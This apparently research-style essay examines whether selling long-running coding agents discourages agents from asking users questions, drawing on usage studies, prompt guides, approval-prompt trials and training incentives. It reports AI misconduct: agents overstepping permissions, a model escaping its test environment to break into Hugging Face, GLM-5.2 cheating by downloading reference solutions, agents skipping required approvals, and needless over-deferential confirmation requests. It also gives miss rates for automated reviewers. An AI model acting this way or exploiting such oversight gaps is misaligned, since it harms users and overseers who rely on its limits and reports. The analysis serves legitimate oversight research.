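Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, come closer to counting missed questions. They used a language model to search 20,574 sessions, some from an earlier release of *SWE-chat*, and found 16,118 breakdowns that led the developer to object. In 26.95% of these, the agent had misread what the developer wanted, and in 44.10% of those misreadings, the developer had left an important gap in the request. One agent, for example, took a request for pagination to mean endless scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages.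 A short question might therefore have prevented roughly 1,900 breakdowns, or about 12% of the total.

The same study also documents the opposite complaint, that some agents kept asking for confirmation after developers had told them, sometimes repeatedly, to stop. Tang and colleagues class this as breaking an explicit instruction, the most common kind of breakdown. The same category includes cases in which agents marked work as done without the approval a developer had required. Most breakdowns wasted effort and reduced trust rather than causing lasting damage, but 91.49% of the cases that the records show being resolved needed an explicit correction from the user.

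### Could agents handle more independence than they get?

Anthropic concluded from three pieces of evidence that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. If that is right, many stops in ordinary use are unnecessary, and longer turns would suggest that users are catching up with what agents can already do.

The longest turns grew smoothly. If model capability alone set their length, it should have jumped with each new model. Growth between releases suggests that people were letting the same model work for longer, and so could have done this earlier. This is a good argument that something besides the model was keeping turns short. However, Claude Code itself was improving daily, and a longer turn isn't necessarily a successful one.

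In Anthropic's internal records, Claude Code's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is the study's best evidence that less intervention can accompany better results. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 both came out during those months, so staff may have stepped in less because the agents needed less help. In that case, the independence staff gave the agents would have grown along with the agents' ability, and the figures wouldn't show that it had lagged behind. The records also come from people who build the product, and Claude judged whether their tasks had succeeded.

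The third piece of evidence is a comparison of the 99.9th percentile turn, which lasted about 42 minutes, with METR's time horizon for Opus 4.5, which was nearly five hours. Anthropic warns that the turn is measured in elapsed time and the horizon by how long tasks take people, and says in a footnote that it does "not attempt to reason across these metrics". Yet it concludes in the main text that, taken together, they suggest people give models less latitude than the models can handle. The difference in hours doesn't support that, because an agent working seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour human task in about the same 42 minutes.

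The five-hour horizon for Opus 4.5 is for a 50% success rate. At 80%, the horizon would be roughly 50 to 70 minutes of human work, going by the ratio in METR's original study. Someone who wants a dependable result therefore has reason to hand over jobs much shorter than five hours.

How much work a user can sensibly hand an agent without checking in depends on the consequences of failure. A failed attempt on a benchmark does the user no harm. But suppose a developer has a job that would save five hours if the agent got it right and take eight hours to find and undo if the agent got it wrong. At a 50% success rate, delegating the job loses an hour and a half on average (half of five minus half of eight). If a 10-minute conversation partway through raised the success rate to 80%, the developer would gain more than two hours on average, so the interruption would make the job worth delegating.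 An outside observer might instead see a user repeatedly stopping an agent that could do the whole job, and call the gap between what it could do and what it was allowed to do an overhang.

Real requests also contain gaps like those Tang and colleagues found. METR tries to keep such gaps out of its tasks, so an agent that does well on its benchmark may still need to ask the user questions.

The case for an overhang is stronger for individual actions than for plans. Users approve 97% of prompts, and if most of these concern routine commands, agents could have run those commands without waiting. Anthropic suspects that many users click through without reading. If so, the prompts also improved safety less than they seemed to. Users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that they still have a good deal to contribute before the work begins.

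A direct test would give similar users the same jobs, randomly vary how readily the agent stops to consult them, and compare both the finished work and the time people spend fixing it. If the agents that stopped less did equally well, the extra stops would have been unnecessary. Usage records can't show this, because people choose how much freedom to give an agent partly based on how well they expect it to do.

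## Do sales of long-running agents work against agents that check in?

Companies have to decide how often their agents should stop to ask questions, but they don't have results from a test like that. Commercial pressure could bias the decision. If buyers compare agents by how many hours they work unattended, a question hurts the product because it ends the unattended run and takes up the customer's attention. Companies would then have a reason to sell agents that ask less, even when a question would improve the work.

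The argument has five steps, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Companies advertise how long their agents work unattended | Documented in launch announcements since May 2025 |
| Buyers prefer the agent with more unattended hours | Inferred; usage data show that people avoid approval prompts, but not that they compare hours |
| A question costs attention and stops the work | True if the agent waits for the answer, but some agents can now ask and continue |
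| Companies discourage questions through defaults and instructions | Documented, with exceptions for risky or blocked work |
| They do this in order to sell longer runs | Partly documented for approval prompts, and inferred for other questions |

The last step is the hardest to establish because users may dislike interruptions anyway. In that case, companies would make many of the same choices even if nobody had advertised a seven-hour run.

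### What developers tell agents about asking

How often an agent asks questions depends partly on its training and partly on the standing instructions in its prompt. OpenAI publishes sample instructions that other developers can copy into their own products, so its advice on asking questions is public.

*GPT-5 for Coding*, a short OpenAI guide from 2025, contains the bluntest example: "Do not ask the human to confirm or clarify assumptions". The agent should choose the most reasonable assumption, act on it and document it for the user to read afterwards. The guide's reason is that the agent can always adjust later. That is sensible when a wrong guess is easy to undo. In the earlier example of the customer database, the agent could adjust only if someone noticed the missing accounts before the firm deleted the old copy.

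The example illustrates a tip about controlling an agent's eagerness, which also includes advice to specify when the agent should check in. In its longer guide to GPT-5, OpenAI offered persistence instructions that cut down on unnecessary questions, but also advised developers to separate safe actions from risky ones and decide when the agent should hand a task back, according to The Decoder. For instance, an agent should hand back more readily during a payment than during a search, and take more care when deleting files than when searching them.

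OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (November 2025) includes a sample prompt that instructs an agent to be "extremely biased for action". If a request is somewhat ambiguous, the agent should make the change anyway. If the user asks whether to do something and the agent's answer is yes, the agent should also do it, though a user who asks "should we delete the old backups?" may only want an opinion. OpenAI explains that GPT-5.1 sometimes ended long tasks before completing them. The prompt therefore treats stopping with the work unfinished and stopping to ask as the same fault.

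Elsewhere in the guide, OpenAI shows how to get more communication from the same model. One sample prompt requires an update at least every six steps or eight tool calls. An update needs no reply, so a person can follow the work and intervene without the agent having to stop. Another prompt, for booking a restaurant table, tells the agent to ask for a missing name or time rather than guess.

The closest connection between run time and these instructions is in OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*. OpenAI lists the ability to work autonomously "for hours" among the model's new features, then supplies a default prompt telling the agent not to end its turn with clarifications "unless truly blocked". The prompt began as the default for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI had advertised as working for more than 24 hours. OpenAI says it refined the prompt on internal tests of correctness, completeness and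 bias for action, among other things. None of this shows that OpenAI wrote the instruction in order to lengthen runs.

OpenAI also recommends turning up the model's autonomy for such tests, "though in actual usage more clarification may be desirable". This acknowledges, unusually directly, that settings that suit a test may make an agent ask real users too few questions. The default prompt does require the agent to stop at once and ask how to proceed if it notices unexpected changes to the files it is working on. If it keeps rereading or re-editing the same files without clear progress, it should end its turn with a summary and any questions it needs answered.

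OpenAI's current advice is for a model that is more inclined to wait. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. For work that can proceed without supervision, OpenAI offers a prompt that tells the model to stop for clarification only if the scope of the task changes significantly, it meets a concrete obstacle, the user needs to make a decision, or the next action is irreversible or destructive.

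Those exceptions would cover most of the questions worth asking, including the one about closed accounts. The agent still has to recognise that a decision belongs to the user, which the agent in that example failed to do. A stricter sample prompt in the guide tells the agent to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and not to stop with a partial answer unless it has no way to proceed. A developer who copied only that prompt would get an agent that asks fewer questions.

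From 2025 to late 2026, OpenAI consistently gave developers ways to make agents ask fewer questions, and its exceptions became more specific. These are samples that developers can edit, and OpenAI's guides don't show how many products use them.

### Asking without stopping

An agent can also ask a question and continue with other work while it waits. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that the model fills in routine gaps from context and asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, the model can continue with anything that doesn't depend on the reply. If no reply comes, it makes sensible assumptions but waits on consequential decisions.

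In the database example, the agent waited 20 minutes for an answer. If it had moved the open accounts in the meantime, it could have kept the records complete and finished as early as the agent that guessed and lost records. The question would still have taken some of the owner's attention, but it would not have delayed the work.

An agent that asks this way can run for a long time and still check in, so the two conflict less than supposed. This approach works less well when every remaining step depends on the answer, or when the user is asleep. If the user is asleep, the outcome depends on whether the agent correctly recognises which decisions are consequential.

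### An agent that runs until put to sleep

In August 2026, *Wired* reported that OpenAI was testing a Persistent mode for Codex (summarised in Miranda, 2026, *OpenAI desarrolla una IA que trabaja sola durante días enteros*). In this mode, Codex keeps working until the user puts it to sleep. After answering a request, it looks for useful follow-up tasks, and it may message the user unprompted, but sparingly. OpenAI confirmed the test and said it had no near-term plans to launch the mode. *Wired* found the code in Codex's command-line version, and Gizmodo's *Nevertheless, OpenAI Persists With New Always-On Agent* adds that features in that version tend to spread to the others.

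An agent in this mode would spend much of its time idle. *Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* (2026), a commentary on the prompt template in Codex's public code, describes a cycle in which the agent wakes, checks the work, acts if necessary and goes back to sleep. It wakes every one to three minutes while a task is active and less often when progress is slow. Before sleeping, it records the goal, the status, the conditions for completion and the time of the next check.

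According to the commentary, the mode is best suited to jobs with about one minute of work for every ten minutes of waiting, such as watching a software release. On such a job, an agent on duty for 24 hours would work for about two hours and 11 minutes. If companies start to advertise runs in this mode, the hours will be an even worse measure of the work done than they are now.

The instruction to message sparingly mainly concerns status reports, which weakens it as evidence against check-ins. The agent should not repeat itself or write merely because it has woken up. The template also states that "Persistence does not broaden that scope", where the scope is what the user has authorised. Miranda reports that the agent may use earlier instructions to choose between follow-up tasks but not to infer new permission, and that it needs approval to change anything outside the user's system.

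*Fix the Code* illustrates the difference with an invented example based on the template. An agent repairs an unreliable software test, waits until all the automatic checks pass and reports the result. It has also noticed two similar risks in the same file and asks before changing them. An agent that looks for more work will probably reach the limits of its permission more often than one that stops when it finishes. If it follows the template, Persistent mode could produce more requests for approval as well as longer runs. OpenAI had not switched the mode on for users by early September, so nobody outside the company could see whether the model followed both instructions.

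Models also often misjudge when to interrupt, which is a reason to limit their messages regardless of run time. The commentary cites ProAgentBench, a benchmark on which the best model was right 64.4% of the time about whether to step in and offer help. It also attributes the failure of ChatGPT Pulse, a daily briefing that OpenAI retired in June 2026 after nine months, partly to messages that came when users didn't want them and silence when they did. Telling an agent to write less is a crude remedy for poor timing because it may also suppress useful messages.

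### Approval prompts and the people who click through them

The largest documented reduction in stops is in approval prompts, and it comes from Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026. By default, Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit certain files and run local commands, and it needs permission to do anything else. With Auto-review, a second agent decides whether to give that permission. Codex then stops for human approval about 200 times less often, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026).

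They illustrate this with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted a user in the manual mode. Auto-review approved 713 of the 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

Trębacz and colleagues give two reasons for the change: frequent approval prompts annoy people and often make long background sessions impossible. The prompts also lead people to weaken their own protection. Some users switch to a mode with no sandbox, and a sizable minority inside OpenAI had told Codex to allow every command beginning with "python", which permits almost anything. Others approved commands they did not understand or had stopped reading.

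Anthropic gave similar reasons for making auto mode, its own version, the default in August 2026. It said the change would enable "longer-running autonomous work" and catch more dangerous commands than manual review. It added that fewer stops make it more practical to leave a model running for hours. In October, it announced it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps.

To test the safety claim, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

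The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no data of their own to lose, so an engineer protecting a company's live database might read more carefully. But the 97% approval rate among Claude Code's real users is consistent with the study's result. The second model also let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and OpenAI's Auto-review missed about 10% of test cases in which an agent went further than the user wanted.

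Approval fatigue is therefore a good reason to remove routine prompts, regardless of the effect on run time, but a poor reason to remove an agent's own questions. A prompt that appears before every network request gives the user little indication of whether the request is unusual. A question from an agent that rarely asks suggests that something about the job needs a decision, and the user is more likely to notice it without 700 routine prompts beforehand.

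### The case against compulsory approval

A government or an employer could respond to long unattended runs by requiring a person to approve every action. Anthropic argued against such rules in its February 2026 study of agent use, saying it expects them to "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It thinks rules should instead focus on whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene effectively.

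The later trial with paid testers supports the first part of this argument. The testers rejected only six commands that auto mode had allowed. If every command had needed approval from both the tester and auto mode, the share of dangerous commands stopped would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%. A law that required human approval instead of auto mode would have done much worse than auto mode alone.

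The argument doesn't extend to a rule that requires approval only for a few consequential steps, such as deleting production data or sending money. People would see far fewer prompts, and the 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that they pay attention when a decision seems important. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions before high-stakes changes to live systems.

Anthropic's own alternative is also harder to meet than it sounds, because someone who starts an agent at bedtime is not in a position to intervene until morning. Until then, the safeguards are the second model, the limits on the agent's access and the agent's willingness to stop. Instructing the agent not to ask weakens the last of these.

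Most of the evidence also comes from software, where people can test a result before releasing it. Anthropic notes that experienced users may move from approving actions to monitoring the work more slowly, or in a different way, in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome, since compulsory approvals would make its agents slower and less attractive. That doesn't change the trial's numbers, but it is a reason for someone else to repeat the trial.

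### Do longer runs earn more?

Usage-based pricing may give sellers a financial reason to prefer agents that don't stop. OpenAI charges developers $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra. An agent uses no billable tokens while it waits for an answer, but one that guesses wrong may use many, first to do the work incorrectly and then to redo it.

An agent that needs to write a million tokens to complete a job would write 1.5 million if a wrong guess halfway through forced it to redo the second half. Excluding the cost of input tokens, the customer would pay $75 instead of $50. A question that prevented the mistake would save the customer $25 and reduce OpenAI's revenue by the same amount.

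However, selling more tokens does not require longer runs. OpenAI's fast mode for Astra runs at up to twice the standard speed for twice the price. The same million tokens then cost $100 and take as little as half the time, so OpenAI earns more from the shorter run. It also offers discounts on GPT-6.2 to developers who allow two or eight hours for a response. In both cases, customers pay more to get the work sooner. A company that followed these prices would try to sell more work and faster work, and would gain nothing from a longer run time in itself.

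Subscriptions weaken the incentive further. ChatGPT subscribers can use Astra within their existing allowance and buy credits beyond it. Until a subscriber reaches that limit, a longer run adds to OpenAI's computing costs and brings in no extra money. Anthropic stopped charging subscribers for the extra tokens that auto mode's reviewing model uses, so on those plans Anthropic now covers the cost of removing the stops. It presumably expects a return from customers who like the product and so stay or use it more, not from billing them by the hour.

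Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argued at the Astra launch that customers should compare models by another measure, the price per task. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026), he said that token pricing "doesn't make any sense" and that buyers want to know what a task will cost. An expensive model that gets a job right the first time can cost less than a cheap one that needs dozens of retries and human corrections. OpenAI put Astra's cost per completed software engineering task at about 57% below its predecessor's. It also advertises that it trained the model to finish tasks with fewer tokens and retries.

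Under that measure, a question that prevents a failed attempt makes the product look better. In the example above, it would cut the price of the completed task from $75 to $50. OpenAI still bills by the token, so Brockman's argument affects how it competes more than how it charges. But competition limits how much a seller can gain from waste, because a customer who can see the bill for each finished job can switch to a model that costs less. Rakuten's team already chooses models this way.

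Sellers can therefore profit from unnecessary work at these prices, but the prices aren't evidence that any company has discouraged questions for that reason. In 2026 the largest sellers were advertising less work per task.

### Selling agents that stay within bounds

Companies also compete on how well their agents respect limits. OpenAI opened the Astra announcement by calling it the world's most intelligent and aligned model, and supported the claim about alignment with a new test. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%. Sol was tested without the safeguards in the released product, so its result doesn't show how often customers' agents broke their limits on difficult jobs.

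The test was a response to an incident that July, when OpenAI's models left their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI paused some of its training. According to Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach, Adds New Safeguards* (2026), the pause included reinforcement learning, and in mid-August OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its controls.

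The main model involved in the incident was an internal research model that OpenAI described as "trained to be highly persistent and diligent in its work", according to CyberScoop. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists "Persistence is valuable, but can amplify misalignment" as one of its lessons. Customers who pay for long runs are paying for the same persistence, which keeps an agent working through obstacles. But OpenAI never intended this model for public use, so its training can't be attributed to customers' demand for a particular product.

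At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said that people have to be able to trust models more as the models do more on their own, and that OpenAI took particular care to teach Astra to stay within what the user intended (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

This gives developers a commercial incentive to build agents that show restraint, but only a partial incentive to build agents that ask. An agent that reaches the limit of its permissions can stay within bounds by asking, by finding another permitted route or by giving up. All three would score 0% on OpenAI's test. OpenAI also presents good behaviour as a reason to delegate more, with greater confidence in the model's judgement. A company can therefore market reliable limits and long unattended runs together, because a customer who trusts an agent not to overstep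 has less need to watch it.

OpenAI accepted some interruptions, so uninterrupted run time was not its only concern. It released Astra with extra safety checks that can slow, pause or stop a task, even when the work is legitimate. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may have to review an action before the agent continues, while a task run through the API stops when a check interrupts it.

### What customers seem to want

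OpenAI's new test and extra checks do not show that customers changed their minds after the July incident, because the company also had to satisfy regulators, journalists and its own staff. The move towards fewer approvals continued after the incident. Anthropic's new default took effect on 14 August, OpenAI announced its safeguards on 18 August, and the reports about Persistent mode came on 27 August. The most visible change was that companies selling independence put more emphasis on automatic checks and limits.

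Sales records or a survey of buyers could show whether customers became more cautious, but the evidence the companies have published describes people who already use the product. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands to run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 62% had either bypassed permission checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. Many users dislike approval prompts enough to turn off some or all of them.

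Anthropic also reports that auto mode users on its business plans produce about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review). If auto mode caused the increase, that would be a good reason to buy an agent that stops less, but people who chose auto mode may already have been more productive than those who didn't. The figure also counts all submitted code, including any the companies didn't keep.

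Anthropic's customers give different reasons for using auto mode. Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles, runs research agents overnight and reviews their code in the morning, so it values unattended hours. Gusto, a payroll company, wanted to keep engineers who were tired of approval requests from switching off permission checks entirely, which would have left it with less protection than auto mode provides.

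Complaints about agents' questions are also easy to find. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building with GPT-5* lists "over-deference" among the recurring problems the company saw while working with hundreds of startups. It doesn't define the term, but needless requests for confirmation would fit. In *Constantly asking for permission*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer complains that an agent could no longer get anything done because it kept asking for confirmation it had already received. Another customer, in *GPT-5 Breaks the Agents SDK and Tool Calling*, reports that GPT-5 responded to a request for Tuesday night's weather by asking which Tuesday, although the prompt included the current date.

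Neither developer mentions how long a run lasts. The weather request should have taken seconds, and the question was annoying because the agent already had the answer. A customer could make these complaints about bad questions and still want the agent to ask good ones.

Some customers have made the opposite complaint, that agents act without asking. In *GPT-5.5 has become reckless* (2026), a forum post from June, a user describes asking the model to analyse some bugs. The model requested permission for its first fix, which failed. When told to keep looking, it applied a second fix without giving the user a chance to refuse, and that failed too. The user aborted the third attempt. Three posts can't show which complaint is more common, but they show that developers lose customers' goodwill both when agents ask too often and when they don't ask enough.

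### Advertised hours or dislike of interruptions?

Some of the product choices make more sense as attempts to avoid annoying users than as attempts to lengthen runs. Under the GPT-5.1 prompt, an agent is supposed to carry out a change even when the user has only asked whether it would be a good idea. On a small job, that saves the user from typing "please do it" but adds almost nothing to the run time. Rules against repeating a status report also add almost nothing, because the report wouldn't have stopped the agent.

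Questions that let the agent continue working take as much of the user's attention as any other question, so they do little for someone who dislikes interruptions. But the agent does not have to wait for an answer. This suggests that OpenAI also wants to keep the work moving while the user is busy elsewhere, which is the practical benefit behind the advertised hours.

OpenAI and Anthropic both cite longer unattended work as a benefit of removing approval prompts, along with less user frustration and better safety. Sales of long-running agents are therefore a documented part of why those prompts disappeared. There is weaker evidence that sales also discourage agents from asking their own questions. OpenAI explains its instructions on such questions mainly as a way to address unfinished work, and Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, while also advertising runs of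 several days.

Wanting to sell unattended work is also different from wanting to publish a large number of hours. By the autumn of 2026, run times had become less prominent in launch announcements, yet Anthropic was still extending auto mode to more products, so the demand for fewer stops evidently didn't depend on published run times. The clearest sign that publishing run times has had its own effect would be a company that found its agent did better work when it checked in more often, but rejected the change because it shortened the runs. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has described making such a decision about these products.

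## Does the measure steer how agents are trained and tested?

If companies train agents mostly on tasks with nobody to consult, the agents may learn to guess where they should ask, even if the companies don't intend it. Developers would find that habit harder to remove than an instruction not to ask questions, which they can delete from the prompt.

### How a score becomes a training target

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat what it did in its high-scoring attempts. It requires a task, the tools to do it and a way to score the result, which developers together call an environment. A benchmark task that a program can score already has all three. A company can build thousands of similar tasks, so it doesn't need to train on the benchmark itself.

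An agent can't raise its score by asking a question if the environment has nobody to answer it. Suppose a task's instructions can be read in two equally likely ways, and a model attempts the task eight times. In six attempts it guesses, and is right in three. In the other two it stops to ask, gets no answer and fails. If success earns one point and failure none, the average score is 0.375. Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common training method, rewards each attempt according to how far its score is above or below the group's average. Guesses score 0.5 on average, which is 0.125 above the group's average, and attempts that ask score 0.375 below it, so the model learns to ask less.

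The result reverses if someone answers and the agent then succeeds. The average rises to 0.625, asking comes out 0.375 above it, and guessing 0.125 below. In general, asking pays when

*q* − *c* > *p*

where *p* is the chance of success after a guess, *q* is the chance of success after asking, and *c* is whatever the developer deducts for taking up a person's time. With nobody in the environment, *q* is zero if asking ends the attempt. If the agent can continue without a reply, *q* equals *p*, so the question gains nothing and the pressure against it is only as strong as *c*. A developer who wanted long uninterrupted stretches could set *c* high.

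On tasks with complete instructions, such as METR's, an agent rightly learns that asking questions is useless. It may then carry that habit over to jobs whose instructions have gaps. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) observes that current benchmarks "mostly reward confident, definitive answers". This describes what developers measure, but doesn't show how much models' habits change as a result.

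They also cite a 2019 experiment by Carroll and colleagues with the video game *Overcooked*, in which players cook meals together. Agents trained for cooperative play scored far higher with human partners than agents trained only with copies of themselves. Those agents were much simpler than today's language models, but the result shows that leaving people out of training can make an agent worse at working with them.

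### Models trained for long tasks

Some developers train specifically for long work. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to continue across several context windows, and Z.ai trained GLM-5.2, the successor to GLM-5.1, on long-running tasks such as deep research, performance optimisation and complex debugging. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, these tasks ran so long that Z.ai had to split each attempt into pieces, which made it hard to compare an attempt with the average of its group. The company switched to having a second model, called a critic, judge each attempt individually.

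Coding tasks in reinforcement learning usually have a pass-or-fail check, and an agent with internet access can pass by downloading the reference solution. GLM-5.2 took such shortcuts more often than its predecessor. Z.ai added a filter to flag suspicious tool calls and a language model to judge the flagged calls, then fed the agent dummy data whenever it tried to cheat.

Z.ai could tell from the tool call that an agent had cheated by downloading a solution. A lucky guess about what the user wanted is harder to catch because it passes the same check as good work. To discourage such guesses, a developer would have to decide in advance which choices should be left to the user and score the agent on whether it asked about them.

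Documentation shows that both models were trained for long tasks, but not that either was trained to avoid checking in with users. An agent must be able to continue past a full context window whether or not it asks questions. Z.ai has not disclosed GLM-5.2's training data, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the training tasks included a user who could answer.

### OpenAI's automated researcher

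OpenAI has made working without people a research goal as well as a product feature. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was plausible that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He called these goals the "core thrust of our research program", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*.

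About six months before the first deadline, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained how an intern differs from a researcher in an interview that The Transcript Desk published as *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*. He distinguished them by how long the system can work autonomously and how specific its task has to be. An intern can test a particular idea for improving a model, while a researcher could take an instruction as broad as "improve the model". Pachocki expected Codex to become more autonomous and run for longer.

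This is the clearest evidence that time spent working alone is part of a research goal at a leading company. But the goal also includes handling vaguer instructions, which tend to give an agent more to ask about. OpenAI defines its intern as working "under human direction" and the system it wants by 2028 as under human supervision.

When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had met the first goal, it added that agents still needed "significant human steering". Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one intervention. In November, the company reported rates of success without intervention. Between March and October, they rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates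 Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from better models and how much from better choices of task.

Success without intervention is a more useful figure than run time because a failed run doesn't count. This measure could still discourage agents from asking questions if answering one counts as an intervention. For example, suppose an agent completes 46 of 100 tasks alone and fails the rest. A new version asks one question on each of 10 tasks the old version completed and 20 it failed, and succeeds on all 30. It completes the other 36 alone, as before. Total successes rise from 46 to 66, but the rate of success without intervention falls from 46% to 36%.

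Anthropic uses a measure that leaves more room for check-ins. It estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, meaning that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes an example from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. Under Anthropic's definition, that task should still count as led by Claude. A company can therefore track growing independence without penalising an agent for asking questions, although Anthropic's figure relies partly on ratings by Claude.

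### Time horizons in forecasts of automated research

Many forecasters also start from METR's chart when predicting when AI systems will be able to do research alone. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

The simplest forecast extends the trend at a constant rate. Kwa, who defends this use of the data, wrote that it would put a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. The forecast changes a great deal if the doublings themselves speed up. If the first doubling takes *D* months and each later one takes *r* times as long as the one before, *n* doublings take

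*D*(1 − *r*<sup>*n*</sup>) / (1 − *r*)

months. Ten doublings would turn a five-hour horizon into one of about two and a half working years. Starting with a six-month doubling, they would take 60 months at a constant pace. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, they would take 39 months, and if each took 10% more, 96 months. In the accelerating case, even an infinite number of doublings would fit into 60 months. Some forecasters accept this because an AI that could do any task a person can would have no upper limit on its horizon.

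The AI Futures Project's model has a similar parameter for how much harder each doubling is than the one before. In METR's January 2026 note, Kwa warned that this parameter alone could move the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and that there was little data to set it. These forecasts take their starting point and recent slope from the time horizon, but the dates they predict depend heavily on an assumption about how the trend continues.

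A forecast could influence research by making one number the accepted sign of progress. Transformer reports that researchers, engineers and businesspeople have all shared METR's chart widely, so people who build agents do see it. OpenAI also described the intern it aims to build by how long its tasks would take a human. This doesn't show that OpenAI chose the goal because of the chart, since a company trying to automate research would need agents to handle longer tasks even if METR had never published anything.

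### The case against leaving people out

Some critics object to the goal itself. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face argue that risks to people grow as users give up control. They define five levels of autonomy, drawing on research, industry surveys and the marketing of agents. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the fourth, the model decides whether the program continues, as in the loop behind Codex. At the fifth, it can write and run new code beyond limits set in advance.

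They then considered how autonomy affects 14 values, including privacy, safety and efficiency. They found that more autonomy can bring benefits such as saving people time, but also increases risks to privacy, safety and security. They saw no clear benefit in the fifth level and recommended semi-autonomous systems that keep some human control. To show what such control can prevent, they cited a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People discovered the mistake by checking one warning system against another.

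Mitchell and colleagues base their argument on how agents work, and didn't measure how often agents at each level cause harm. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face itself is the kind of failure they had warned about. However, their levels don't depend on time. An agent could reach the fifth level in a minute, or work for a week inside a restricted sandbox without reaching it. Their argument applies to a long run only if the company achieved it by removing limits or oversight.

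The kind of control people keep also matters. The officers in 1980 had independent information to check, but a user who approves a command from a one-line prompt usually doesn't, which may partly explain why Anthropic's paid testers rejected so few dangerous commands.

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) argue in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* that testing AI systems without people directs research towards replacing workers. They propose "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI system solve a task together. These tests could directly measure whether the system is helpful or easy to understand, and Haupt and Brynjolfsson think they can also be harder and more realistic than tests of AI alone.

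Kulveit and colleagues make a similar proposal and suggest measuring the quality and speed of the team's work, the effect on the person (such as mental effort, learning and overreliance on the AI), and how well the person and the AI communicate and recover from misunderstandings. Unlike uninterrupted run time, a team score would distinguish useful questions from needless ones, because a needless question takes time without improving the result.

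Kulveit and colleagues also cite a finding by Bansal and colleagues that making an AI system more accurate on its own can make the human-AI team perform worse, because people find it harder to predict when a complex model will fail. A developer who looked only at solo scores could therefore release the worse teammate. But Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge other work which found that adding an AI teammate often reduces coordination, communication and trust.

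Benchmarks can also influence research without anyone training on them. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues argue in *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* that when one way of selecting ideas dominates a field, there is nowhere to keep developing ideas that don't fit it. For example, a method that taught agents to ask better questions might not improve scores on a test where nobody answers them, so its inventors might drop it before trying it with users.

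Cognition has tried to correct part of the problem. Its *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) argues that models struggle to infer what users want and to respect unstated constraints, "forcing human intervention", and that most coding benchmarks miss this. Its benchmark scores code against criteria written by open-source maintainers, and gives zero to any solution that fails an essential one. Claude Opus 5.5 led the launch results with 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on the previous version. Strict criteria penalise wrong guesses more heavily, but the score is based on the finished code, so it favours a model that works out the unstated constraint over one that needs to ask. Cognition also treats human intervention as a failure to eliminate.

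### Why testers leave people out

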